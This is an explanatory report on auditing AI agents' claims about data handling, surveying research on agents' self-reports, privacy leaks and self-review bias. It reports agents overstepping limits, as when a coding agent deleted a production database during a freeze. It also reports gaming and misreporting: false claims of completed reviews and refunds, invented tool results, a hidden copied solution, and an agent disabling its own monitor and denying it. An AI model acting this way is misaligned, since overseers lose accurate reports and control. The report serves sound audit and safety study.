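# Independent auditing of AI agents' data handling and compliance claims

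## What is claimed about an agent's handling of data, and who can check it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file reader, a database or an email account. Organisations give agents access to confidential material, and afterwards somebody usually makes a statement about what happened to it. The agent reports what it did, the organisation describes its safeguards, and the company that supplied the model promises to delete what it received. Auditing such a statement means comparing it with evidence, using criteria set beforehand. Accountants and other assurance professionals already work this way, and Zhao (2026) adapts their method in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The difference with agents, Zhao points out, is that their actions may leave no record outside their own logs, which record events as the system runs.

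Outsiders often have little information beyond the claims themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related fields.

### One task, and where the data goes

A law firm might use an agent to read a client's folder, write a summary and email it to a barrister. The firm is the operator, which deploys the agent and is responsible for what the agent does. The provider is the company that supplies the model and usually runs it on its own servers. The harness, the software that runs the agent, sits between the two. The model only produces text, so the harness opens the files and sends the email.

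*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and an agent in a law firm would follow the same one. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the lawyer's request, and sends it to the provider. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. The harness opens the file, appends the contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. By the time the model drafts the summary, the provider has received every document the agent opened, and most of them several times, because Codex resends the full history on each round.

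Next, the model outputs a request to send an email, specifying the recipient, the text and any attachment. The harness passes the request to the mail system, which sends the message outside the firm. The turn ends with a short message to the user, such as "I have sent the summary."

The agent may write that closing message from only part of the conversation history. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the earlier part with a condensed version. An agent that works through four hundred documents and then lists the ones it opened could be relying on that condensed version.

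Each stage leaves copies of the data. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, a database query reveals which records the agent was looking for, the returned rows hold the data itself, the arguments of a tool call may contain personal details the agent has compiled, and the model's written reasoning can restate any of it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, want developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning so that others can reconstruct what an agent did. They also pass on Google's warning that such logs may contain sensitive inputs and need their own protection. A log kept to check whether the client's folder stayed confidential would therefore hold another copy of some of its contents.

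| Place | What arrives there | Who can keep a record |
|---|---|---|
| Model's context | Instructions, request, text of every file opened | Provider and harness |
| Harness | Full history, every tool call and its result | Operator |
| Mail tool | Recipient, text, attachment | Mail system, recipient's server |
| Logs | Copies of any of the above | Whoever runs the logging software |
| Provider's storage | Prompts and answers, for as long as the terms allow | Provider |

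Someone who reads only the final answer sees very little of this. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much such a reader misses when several agents share a task. They wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, put private fields into each, and fixed in advance which fields the task required. Across 4,979 runs on five models, a field that the task did not require appeared in the final answer 27.2% of the time and in messages between the agents 68.8% of the time. With shared memory included, 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, and in 41.7% of all runs the leak did not appear in the final answer. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, after sending another agent the patient's complete medical record.

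The percentages may be quite different today, because the models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have long since overtaken. They also rest on a strict definition of a leak, which counts a diagnosis that passes between two agents inside one hospital even if no outsider reads it. The gap between the answer and the rest of the system does not depend on the model's age, though, since the answer is one of seven channels that the benchmark distinguishes.

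### Who claims what

An agent that says "I sent nothing outside the firm" is making a claim about one task. Whether the claim is true depends on a handful of events within a few minutes, and the agent bases it on whatever remains in its context.

The operator's claim that "a person approves every external email" describes a practice, and it covers every email in some period, including those that nobody in the firm remembers. The operator can usually produce the agent's configuration, which might contain an approval step, but as Zhao notes, a configuration shows only what an agent could do, and finding out what it did requires a record of the run. Infosecurity Magazine made the same distinction for security teams after the agent incidents of 2026, which included the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The operator also cannot leave the question to its supplier, because the ICO, the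 British data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for data protection in the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, though it admits that it is hard to determine who in the supply chain decides how personal data is used and who only processes it.

When a provider says that it deletes data after 30 days, it is making a claim about storage on machines that the customer never sees. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises business users of its API that it will automatically delete inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions. If an automated classifier flags a conversation as a breach of the usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps data that a customer submits with feedback for five years. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default, or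 longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it, and keeps some other data, such as uploaded files, until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also says that it has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic says that it never trains on retained data without express permission.

Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers once it has returned the response. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, this arrangement does not cover third-party tools, and OpenAI likewise leaves data sent to an outside tool server subject to that server's own policies. If the law firm's mail tool belongs to another company, neither provider's promise covers the copy of the summary held there. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has also required 30 days' retention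 for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. According to the same policy, a tamper-proof log records every time a reviewer opens a retained conversation. Eligible customers can add access logs, but others have to take the provider's word for it.

### How a claim can be false without a lie

Whoever makes a claim about an agent's data handling may not know all the relevant facts. An agent that emails the summary to a colleague's address cannot see a rule that forwards the colleague's mail to a private account. A compliance officer may know the approval setting in detail but not know that the mail account also accepts messages by another route. Both would be sincere, so pressing them would produce the same answer.

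A claim can also be wrong because the speaker has the facts but misjudges them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three agents 12 routine office tasks, such as onboarding a new employee or handling a refund, with no attacker present. None of the agents completed all the tasks both correctly and safely. The failures were largely errors of judgement. An agent would fail to recognise a password as sensitive, overlook that a recipient was an outsider, or retrieve far more records than the task needed. An agent that made such an error could still report that it had handled the data properly. Baek and colleagues also found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did. To check whether an email contained credentials, for example, they looked at the text the agent had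 passed to the mail tool and disregarded its closing message. If an agent never sent the email, it disclosed nothing and could look safe, so they marked such items as not applicable instead of counting them as passes.

Misjudgement is a particular worry when a model assesses its own conduct, because models have some tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as theirs (self-attribution bias).

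The remaining possibility is that the speaker knows what happened, weighs it sensibly, and applies the rule wrongly. In a teaching case that Zhao constructs, company policy requires a signed-in person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent. The approval must go through a separate authorisation server and specify the recipient and the attachment. One email goes out after only a confirmation in the agent's chat window. An operator who counts that click as approval will report full compliance in good faith. The agent's sentence about sending nothing outside the firm has a similar problem. On a strict reading, it is false for every agent whose model runs on a provider's servers, because the folder's contents left the firm as soon as the harness passed them to the model. Most lawyers would probably not mean that by "sent", but some clients might.

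A speaker who lacks facts needs a different remedy from one who misreads the rule. More records help only the first. Defining "external" in writing can prevent a misreading, but it won't reveal a hidden forwarding rule.

Operators and providers also have an incentive to mislead, because operators want contracts and providers compete on these promises. In a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said it expected its 30-day requirement to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI was meanwhile testing a system that, it said, could detect misuse across many conversations without access to the customer's text. An admission that loses the speaker customers deserves somewhat more credit than a reassurance that wins them, but neither is evidence of what the servers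 hold. An agent has no contracts to win, but if its training rewarded reports of success more than accurate reports, the effect on its statements would be much the same. Honest ignorance produces errors in both directions, whereas an incentive pushes them towards the answer that suits the speaker and can also affect what the speaker writes down.

### Who does the checking

ANSI, the American standards institute, quotes the international definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets set criteria. Audits are usually classified by the checker's relation to the audited party, which is whoever's conduct is at issue. In the law firm's case, the audited party is the agent together with the people who run it.

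In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. The audit is still first-party if outside consultants conduct it on the organisation's behalf, or if the operator uses a second AI model to review the first, however different the two models are.

A second-party audit is carried out by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, according to the standard wording reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways. A franchise company that takes a share of the restaurant's turnover does one when it sends someone to go through the receipts. The law firm's client would be doing one if it asked to see the agent's records.

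External, independent bodies such as certification firms or government agencies carry out third-party audits. For a restaurant, the equivalent is an outside accountant who checks its annual accounts against published standards.

### What the records can bear

The classification doesn't specify what the checker can examine. If the checker examines records, those records may lack integrity or completeness, which are easy to confuse. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. If a restaurant records its sales in a book, and Tuesday's entry is still the £840 that the waiter wrote that day, the book has integrity. Completeness means that every relevant event has an entry. If a waiter pockets the cash for one table and never records the sale, the book still has integrity but is incomplete. Cryptography can make later changes to a log detectable, which protects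 the entries that exist.

Integrity also doesn't guarantee truth, since the waiter could have written a false figure to begin with. Under auditing standards, auditors therefore test separately for occurrence (the recorded event really happened) and for completeness. As Zhao explains, they test completeness by starting from a source outside the books, such as a third party's confirmation, and looking for the matching entry in the books. For the restaurant, they might look for each payment on the card company's statement in the sales book. For the law firm's agent, the closest equivalent to that statement would be the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing message has to pass through and that the agent's own team does not control. Unless somebody sets up such an independent record, auditors have nothing to match the agent's log against.

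The value of a check depends on who carries it out and what they stand to lose from a bad result. It also depends on which errors the checker shares with the checked. A reviewer who misreads "external" in the same way as the operator will approve the same emails. A second AI model may well come from the same family as the first, since the *Index* found that nearly all of its 30 agents rely on just three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Finally, it matters who wrote the records. A client's own security officer, a second party with an interest in the result, could find an unlogged email in an afternoon using the gateway's log, while a large audit firm with certified independence could not find it from the agent's log alone.

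## How accurate are agents' own accounts of what they did?

Users get an agent's closing report of what it did without extra work, and many will never look at anything else. Researchers test these reports by recording every tool call an agent makes and comparing the report with the record. *MCAIR* (2026), which proposes a way of monitoring agents, reduces the comparison to two yes-or-no questions: whether the agent completed the task, and whether its report claims that it did. The worrying case is a failed task reported as a success, since an agent that fails and says so has still reported faithfully.

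### How a report goes wrong

An agent writes its report by continuing the text in its context, which after a long task may hold only a condensed version of the early steps. Many coding agents can also hand part of a job to subagents, which work separately and send back a summary, so the main agent may never see the files that a subagent opened or skipped. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that Anthropic acknowledges its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

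A model can also report the result of a step that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes one way this happens. The agents were supposed to wait for the result of each action before answering. Among the wrong runs by proprietary models, 469 contained no tool call, and in 462 of those the model had written the action and the final answer in a single output. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the action could start, so the answer gave a result the model had predicted. Across 13 models, the share of wrong runs with invented tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5%. The harness was partly responsible, and stopping the model's output after each action would presumably have prevented most of these cases.

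Several of those models are old, but newer ones still sometimes invent results. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5 (the safety document released with a model), Anthropic asked models to run code, read files or query databases when they had no tool to do so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result on 87% of the 500 prompts, and the slightly older Opus 4.8 on 95%. Anthropic had chosen prompts on which an earlier model failed, so ordinary use should produce fewer invented results.

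An agent's report can be wrong even when the tool has run. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that was supposed to look up defects at a bonding station. It made up a plausible identifier for the station, the query returned no rows, and the agent reported that quality was excellent. In a controlled test, the model made up 43% of the identifiers it used across 72 tool calls. A law firm's agent could make the same mistake when a former client asks for erasure, by searching under the wrong client number, finding nothing, and reporting that the firm holds no data. The log would contain a real query with an empty result, so an auditor would have to check the client number against the firm's own list to find the error.

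These mechanisms could produce errors in any direction, but training may push reports towards claiming success. In reinforcement learning, a model is scored on each attempt at a task. If the grader sees only a convincing summary, a report that claims complete work may score higher than one that admits a gap, and training then reinforces the claim whether or not the agent did the work. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce investigated claims by OpenAI's o3 model about actions it had never taken. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did what it reported. Training would then not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false claims would appear only when the work became long and tedious.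 They did not test either explanation.

### Reports compared with transcripts

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents overstate their work when reporting on jobs they could have completed. They gave agents five sets of files to review, with tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking mathematical proofs before sign-off. They tested twelve models, generally 20 times each per task, and ran the eight proprietary ones in their makers' own command-line tools. The researchers asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to lie. Every set of files fitted into every model's context window, so lack of room could not explain a skipped file.

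The test counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it appeared anywhere in the results of the agent's tool calls. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A judge model then compared the agent's report with a list of the untouched files and classified whether the report disclosed the gap, omitted it, or claimed a complete review.

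| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Kept silent | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

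Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but what it left out would have misled a user almost as much. Because of omissions or false claims, 622 of the 1,140 reports gave a misleading impression of how much the agent had read.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that skipped files missed more of them. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and those that admitted a gap missed 76.8%. When agents admitted a gap, their users would at least have known that somebody needed to read the rest. In a further experiment with six models, requiring the use of subagents got more files read but did not make agents more honest about the reviews that remained incomplete. Depending on the model, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of those reviews.

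These rates don't describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues built tasks that demanded thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Claude models. However, their measure also makes the agents look more thorough than they were, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the lines.

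*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined agents' claims to have changed something, such as a booking or a refund, rather than to have read something. Advani used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight model families and judged success by the final state of a database. In a typical false report, an airline agent tells the customer that it has refunded $686, but the database contains no refund. The agents failed 1,730 tasks and claimed success in 616 of them, or 36% of failures and about 6% of all conversations. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Advani identified false reports by searching for set phrases, a method that agreed with human readers on 91.5% of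 a sample.

In the airline and retail conversations, agents claimed success in nearly half of their failures. In the telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, they did so in only 3%. Agents may report more accurately when somebody else can check, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is a single domain with 15 false reports and differs from the other two in more than checking.

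Missing reports can be more common than false ones. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes agents that had to print a marker as they worked through a task. The harness stopped 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing, and only 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. An auditor who counted only false statements would have missed most of these reporting failures.

The frequency of inaccurate self-reports is harder to establish in real use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in those sessions. This figure does not show what share of all sessions contained a false report. According to the study, a common error by the models that judged the sessions was to conclude that an agent had not done a task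 when it might have done it through tool calls or file edits missing from the chat log. Checking a report against the conversation alone can therefore produce false accusations.

The developers' own tests suggest some progress. Anthropic showed its models transcripts of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as tests that did not pass, and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time, whereas Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 omitted them much less often. Anthropic cautions that its diligence tests are fairly short and simple, which makes them less predictive of behavior on long tasks, where such failures are most likely. The results for Fable 5, released together with Mythos 5, support this caution. On the long reviews in the table above, three quarters of Fable 5's incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

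### What agents say about privacy and what they do

An agent might also describe how it generally treats confidential material, for example by saying it never passes client data to outsiders. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark by Shao and colleagues, tested such statements by asking models whether a disclosure would be acceptable and then having them act as agents in the same situation. Models that answered correctly often went on to leak the information.

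PrivacyLens and its successors use Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises as the view that privacy means appropriate flow of information. Each setting has its own norms about who may receive information, in what form and for what purpose. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist, but sending it to the patient's employer would violate the norms of the medical setting.

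The gap persists in newer models. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) extends the comparison to images. Qwen3-VL-30B was good at recognising when sharing would break a norm, but as an agent it leaked images in over 90% of the cases where it should have withheld them. GPT-5 leaked considerably less, but still often. Most of the leaked images were sent as attachments.

*AgentTell* (2026) covers leaks in which an agent gives a secret away through what it clicks. In one scenario, an agent learns which subscription plan its user has, then visits another website where it can open either general help or a guide to that plan. In 1,383 of 7,630 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it leaked the secret in 784 of those sessions (56.7%). One Claude agent noted that it was moving on without telling the new site about the plan, and then opened the guide for that plan.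 If the user had later asked whether it had disclosed anything, the agent could easily have answered no, since it had never typed the plan's name into a message. The written intentions did sometimes match the behaviour. In 839 of the 840 sessions where an agent named the secret in its notes and then chose the general option, its reasoning cited the privacy instruction.

Exact leakage rates are uncertain, partly because the scoring is sometimes wrong. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) introduces a method for reducing leaks by analysing where information flows, and tests it on items from PrivacyLens. The scoring counted 91 privacy failures, but closer inspection confirmed only 47. After the corrections, the pass rate rose from 75.5% to 86%. The items also judge a single action with the relevant information already in place, whereas a working agent has to find information, retain it and decide what to do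 with it several tasks later.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on his social media posts, the agent deleted his production database, which held real data, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and "destroyed months of work in seconds".

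In a reply reproduced by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent's admission that it had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. But according to Lemkin's posts, the agent also told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation had described the rollback feature all along, explicitly including its use for database changes.

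Most of the public account comes from Lemkin, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) presents the deletion as his claim. Masad independently confirmed the deletion in his reply, but not the conversation about recovery. If Lemkin's account is right, the agent gave one correct and one incorrect report about the same accident, and its tone did not show which was which. A log of the agent's commands could have confirmed the deletion, but not necessarily whether the data was recoverable, because that depended on which backups Replit held.

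According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed its own monitor while copying code and then told the programmer that it had not.

### Can a model say why it did something?

The Replit agent also told Lemkin that it deleted the data because it had panicked when its queries came back empty. An auditor would find this explanation harder to check than the deletion itself, because a command log records each command and its result, but not why the model chose it.

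When a user later asks for a reason, the model writes new text based on the conversation so far. If the harness has condensed the conversation, or if the user pastes the log into a new session, the model has little more information than anyone else reading the same text. It can still produce a fluent explanation because its training text contains many examples of people explaining their mistakes. People often say "I panicked", which may be enough to explain why the model wrote it here.

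Reasoning that the model writes before it acts is better evidence, but it can be incomplete. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's written reasoning left out what had driven its answer.

Anthropic has tried to check Mythos 5's written reasons with a tool that translates the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into short descriptions. In one case, the model was supposed to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but it made a single tool call, declared that there were no relevant papers, and stopped. The descriptions suggested that it was concerned about running out of its token budget (the amount of text it may process). The model had not mentioned this concern, which was unfounded, since a counter showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. In another case, a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history and copied from it.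 In its written reasoning, it presented the choice as ordinary engineering, and it left the source out of its final report. The descriptions suggested that the justification was a rationalisation.

Anthropic warns against taking these descriptions as readouts of the model's thoughts. The tool can invent things too, and a description of a concept shows only that the model associated that concept with the situation. The examples also come from transcripts that Anthropic had already picked out as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how often stated reasons are wrong. They do show that relying on stated reasons alone is risky. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise calls for auditing techniques that go beyond a model's written reasoning.

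An explanation can still give an auditor something to test. If the law firm's agent says it wrote to an address because the address was in the client's folder, an auditor can check the folder. If the address is missing, the explanation is wrong, though finding it there would not prove that it was the agent's reason.

### Training models to confess

Agents often disclose more when asked directly. Anthropic gave its models problems to solve on internal systems where badly set permissions could leak the answers, and checked whether models that had seen a leaked answer reported it. In the vast majority of cases, they admitted it when asked in a follow-up message. They were less likely to mention it in their ordinary report if the instructions described the use of leaked information as cheating. Even when explicitly told to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in around 25% of episodes.

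Developers can also train for such admissions. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its main answer with a confession, which reports how well it complied with its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept this reward separate from the main answer's, so admitting a shortcut did not reduce the model's reward. In tests, the model often confessed to failings that its main answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, 2025) compared several methods on models that state things they believe to be false. Further training on general anti-deception examples, together with prompts that encourage honesty, worked best.

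A confession is valuable because it tells an auditor where to look, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent opens restricted files in 40 of 1,000 tasks and, like Mythos 5 under explicit instructions, reports three quarters of these cases. The auditor receives 30 confessions and 970 clean reports. About 99% of the clean reports are correct, but the ten false ones look the same as the rest, so the auditor needs a record of which files the agent opened to find them. Outside an experiment, the auditor would not know the reporting rate either, because estimating it requires cases where somebody already knows what the agent did.

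Even an honest agent can't confess to an error it doesn't recognise. The factory agent with the invented identifier had no reason to think it had done anything wrong, and neither did the agents in the Singapore and Korean tests that failed to recognise a password as sensitive. The Replit agent, by contrast, overstated the damage when it said it had destroyed months of work, because the work was recoverable.

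Training a model to be honest in one setting does not guarantee honest reports in another. After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work and found that 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. These were ordinary final reports, and the models might have admitted the gaps if asked.

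An agent questioned by an auditor may also be following instructions from its operator, who writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any question). Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it to assert known falsehoods. Before interviewing an agent, an auditor should therefore ask the operator for the system prompt and check that it matches the one the harness sends.

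## Do models judge their own past decisions too leniently?

An agent can report accurately that it emailed a client's file to an outside address and still be wrong about whether it should have done so. Many systems leave that judgement to the model that acted. Coding agents review their own changes before a developer merges them, and an office assistant may rate the risk of an email before the harness sends it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. The researchers found some leniency in every model they studied, though not on every task.

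### The same action in three positions

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers showing which turns came from the user and which from the model. Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. For the baseline, they opened a new conversation, put the action in the user's turn, and asked the model to rate how risky or how correct it was, usually out of ten. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. In the later-turn format, the action appeared in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating.

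The researchers separately varied who had produced the action. In some tests, the model rated something it had written itself. In others, they took something written by a different model or a person and put it in the rating model's turn, so that it looked like the model's own work. Comparing the two separates the effect of writing the action from the effect of appearing to have written it.

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bug reports. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches (proposed changes to the code) would be plausible. To test judgements about security, they planted code comments, seemingly from a maintainer, that asked for something unsafe, and kept only the cases where the model had complied. Other tests used 200 written scenarios of an assistant operating a computer, half of them involving phishing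 or scam emails, and a simulated office in which an assistant threatened with replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Khullar and colleagues report ten models but list eleven, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

### What the ratings showed

On the coding tasks, the researchers used each project's own tests to determine which patches worked, then measured how well the model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ratings scored 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same turn, and 0.92 when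 it did so in a later turn.

If a model added one point to its rating of every patch it had written, its AUROC would not change, because the patches would stay in the same order. The fall in AUROC therefore means that ratings rose more for failing patches, which most needed a critical reviewer, than for working ones. The researchers' plot of the individual ratings confirms this.

These three figures come from one pair of models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Khullar and colleagues describe the pairing inconsistently. In one place GPT-5 rates its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 is the comparison, while in another Claude Sonnet 4 is the model under test. They also give 0.99 both for a model's fresh-context ratings of its own patches and for ratings of patches from elsewhere. The figures are an example of the effect, not an average over all the models.

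In the security tests, models also judged whether a developer should approve the patch. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction when the conversation presented the code as the model's own. Approvals of insecure code rose most in the later-turn format, but AUROC fell more in the same-turn format, so neither format is consistently safer.

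The simulated office is the closest of these tests to an audit of data handling. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had made the same disclosure itself. Most ratings changed far less, but reversals towards leniency were five to ten times as common as reversals towards severity. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models forced to click a phishing link then rated the click as 20% less risky, on average, than when they judged it in isolation.

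Even a small shift in the rating can matter if a rule depends on it. Suppose the law firm's harness holds back every email that the agent rates 7 or higher for risk. An email that would get an 8 in a fresh context gets a 6 when the agent rates it right after writing it, so the harness sends it.

### Why the position matters more than the label

Khullar and colleagues showed models an insecure patch in a fresh context and told them that they had written it, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average risk ratings under these conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings fell much more when a patch that the model really had written was moved back into its own turn.

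One reason may be that a sentence such as "you wrote this" is only a statement in the user's message, while training has taught the model to treat text in its own turn differently. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found evidence of such a difference in a related failure, which he calls the self-correction blind spot. He placed the same error, which could be as simple as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and counted how often the model still reached the correct result.

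The blind spot is the proportion of a model's ability to correct errors that disappears when the error is its own. If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of 100 in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that were not trained to reason at length before answering. These models could evidently recognise many of the errors, since they corrected them when a user made them.

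Tsui attributes the difference to the training data of ordinary chat models, in which answers rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Further training on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced one model's blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that differed depending on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's. When he shifted that pattern towards the one for the user's turn, the models corrected more of their own errors.

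However, his measure doesn't apply directly to audits. When the error was in the model's own answer, nobody asked the model to check anything, and it continued writing. Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, which presumably reduces the blind spot. They leave the internal cause of self-attribution bias to future work.

Models' leniency toward their own past decisions has been compared with choice-supportive bias, the human tendency to look back more favourably on the option one chose than on those one rejected. Mather, Shafir and Johnson described this bias in 2000 as a form of misremembering. A model that can see the exact text of its action isn't relying on memory, so the comparison fits the lenient judgment better than its cause.

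More recent evidence suggests that labels matter more than Khullar and colleagues found. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 elements for a story from a fixed list of 200. The researchers labelled selections "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely, and the models rated them on a seven-point scale. Labelling a selection as the model's own raised its average score by 0.43 points compared with labelling it as another model's. Whether the model had actually made the selection had no measurable effect.

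The two results are fairly close in size. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point out of ten, which Khullar and colleagues treated as small, is 5%. The effect also depends on the question. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility. They did not ask about risk or rule violations, and their models judged selections and proposals, not actions they had just taken. The study shows that current models still respond to apparent authorship, but it isn't a replication of the work on agents.

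Wording also affects what models predict about themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they and a generic AI agent would behave in tests. On six tests where a higher rate meant more harmful behaviour, they predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for the generic agent, or 0.09 lower if they had seen the test items. The predictions about a generic agent were at least as accurate about what the models did. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, and it concerns predictions, not judgements of past decisions. Still, an auditor loses little by asking "should the agent have sent the email?" instead of "should you have sent the email?"

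### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

A firm that wants to know whether its agent can review emails will probably collect some emails, have experts mark the unacceptable ones, and see how many the agent catches. Developers usually test monitors this way because everyone can reuse the same examples and the correct answers are known. However, the agent didn't write those emails, so the test doesn't show whether it judges its own too leniently.

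Khullar and colleagues found that testing a model on patches it didn't write can hide the bias almost completely. When they inserted patches from elsewhere into the model's turn, its ratings still had an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and the later-turn format. The lower figures of 0.89 and 0.92 appeared only when the model rated patches it had written. In comparisons across models, the shift was also largest when a model reviewed its own work. Models seem to recognise their own work, and presenting other work as theirs is often not enough to trigger the effect.

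Fixed examples are sometimes enough to reveal leniency. The 200 computer scenarios were all fixed examples, and ratings were still noticeably more lenient when the action appeared in the model's own turn. But on a set of fixed essays, seven of the ten models were harsher when an essay appeared to be their own. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.42 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74 points. A firm that tested its reviewer on such essays might well conclude that the model was too strict with itself.

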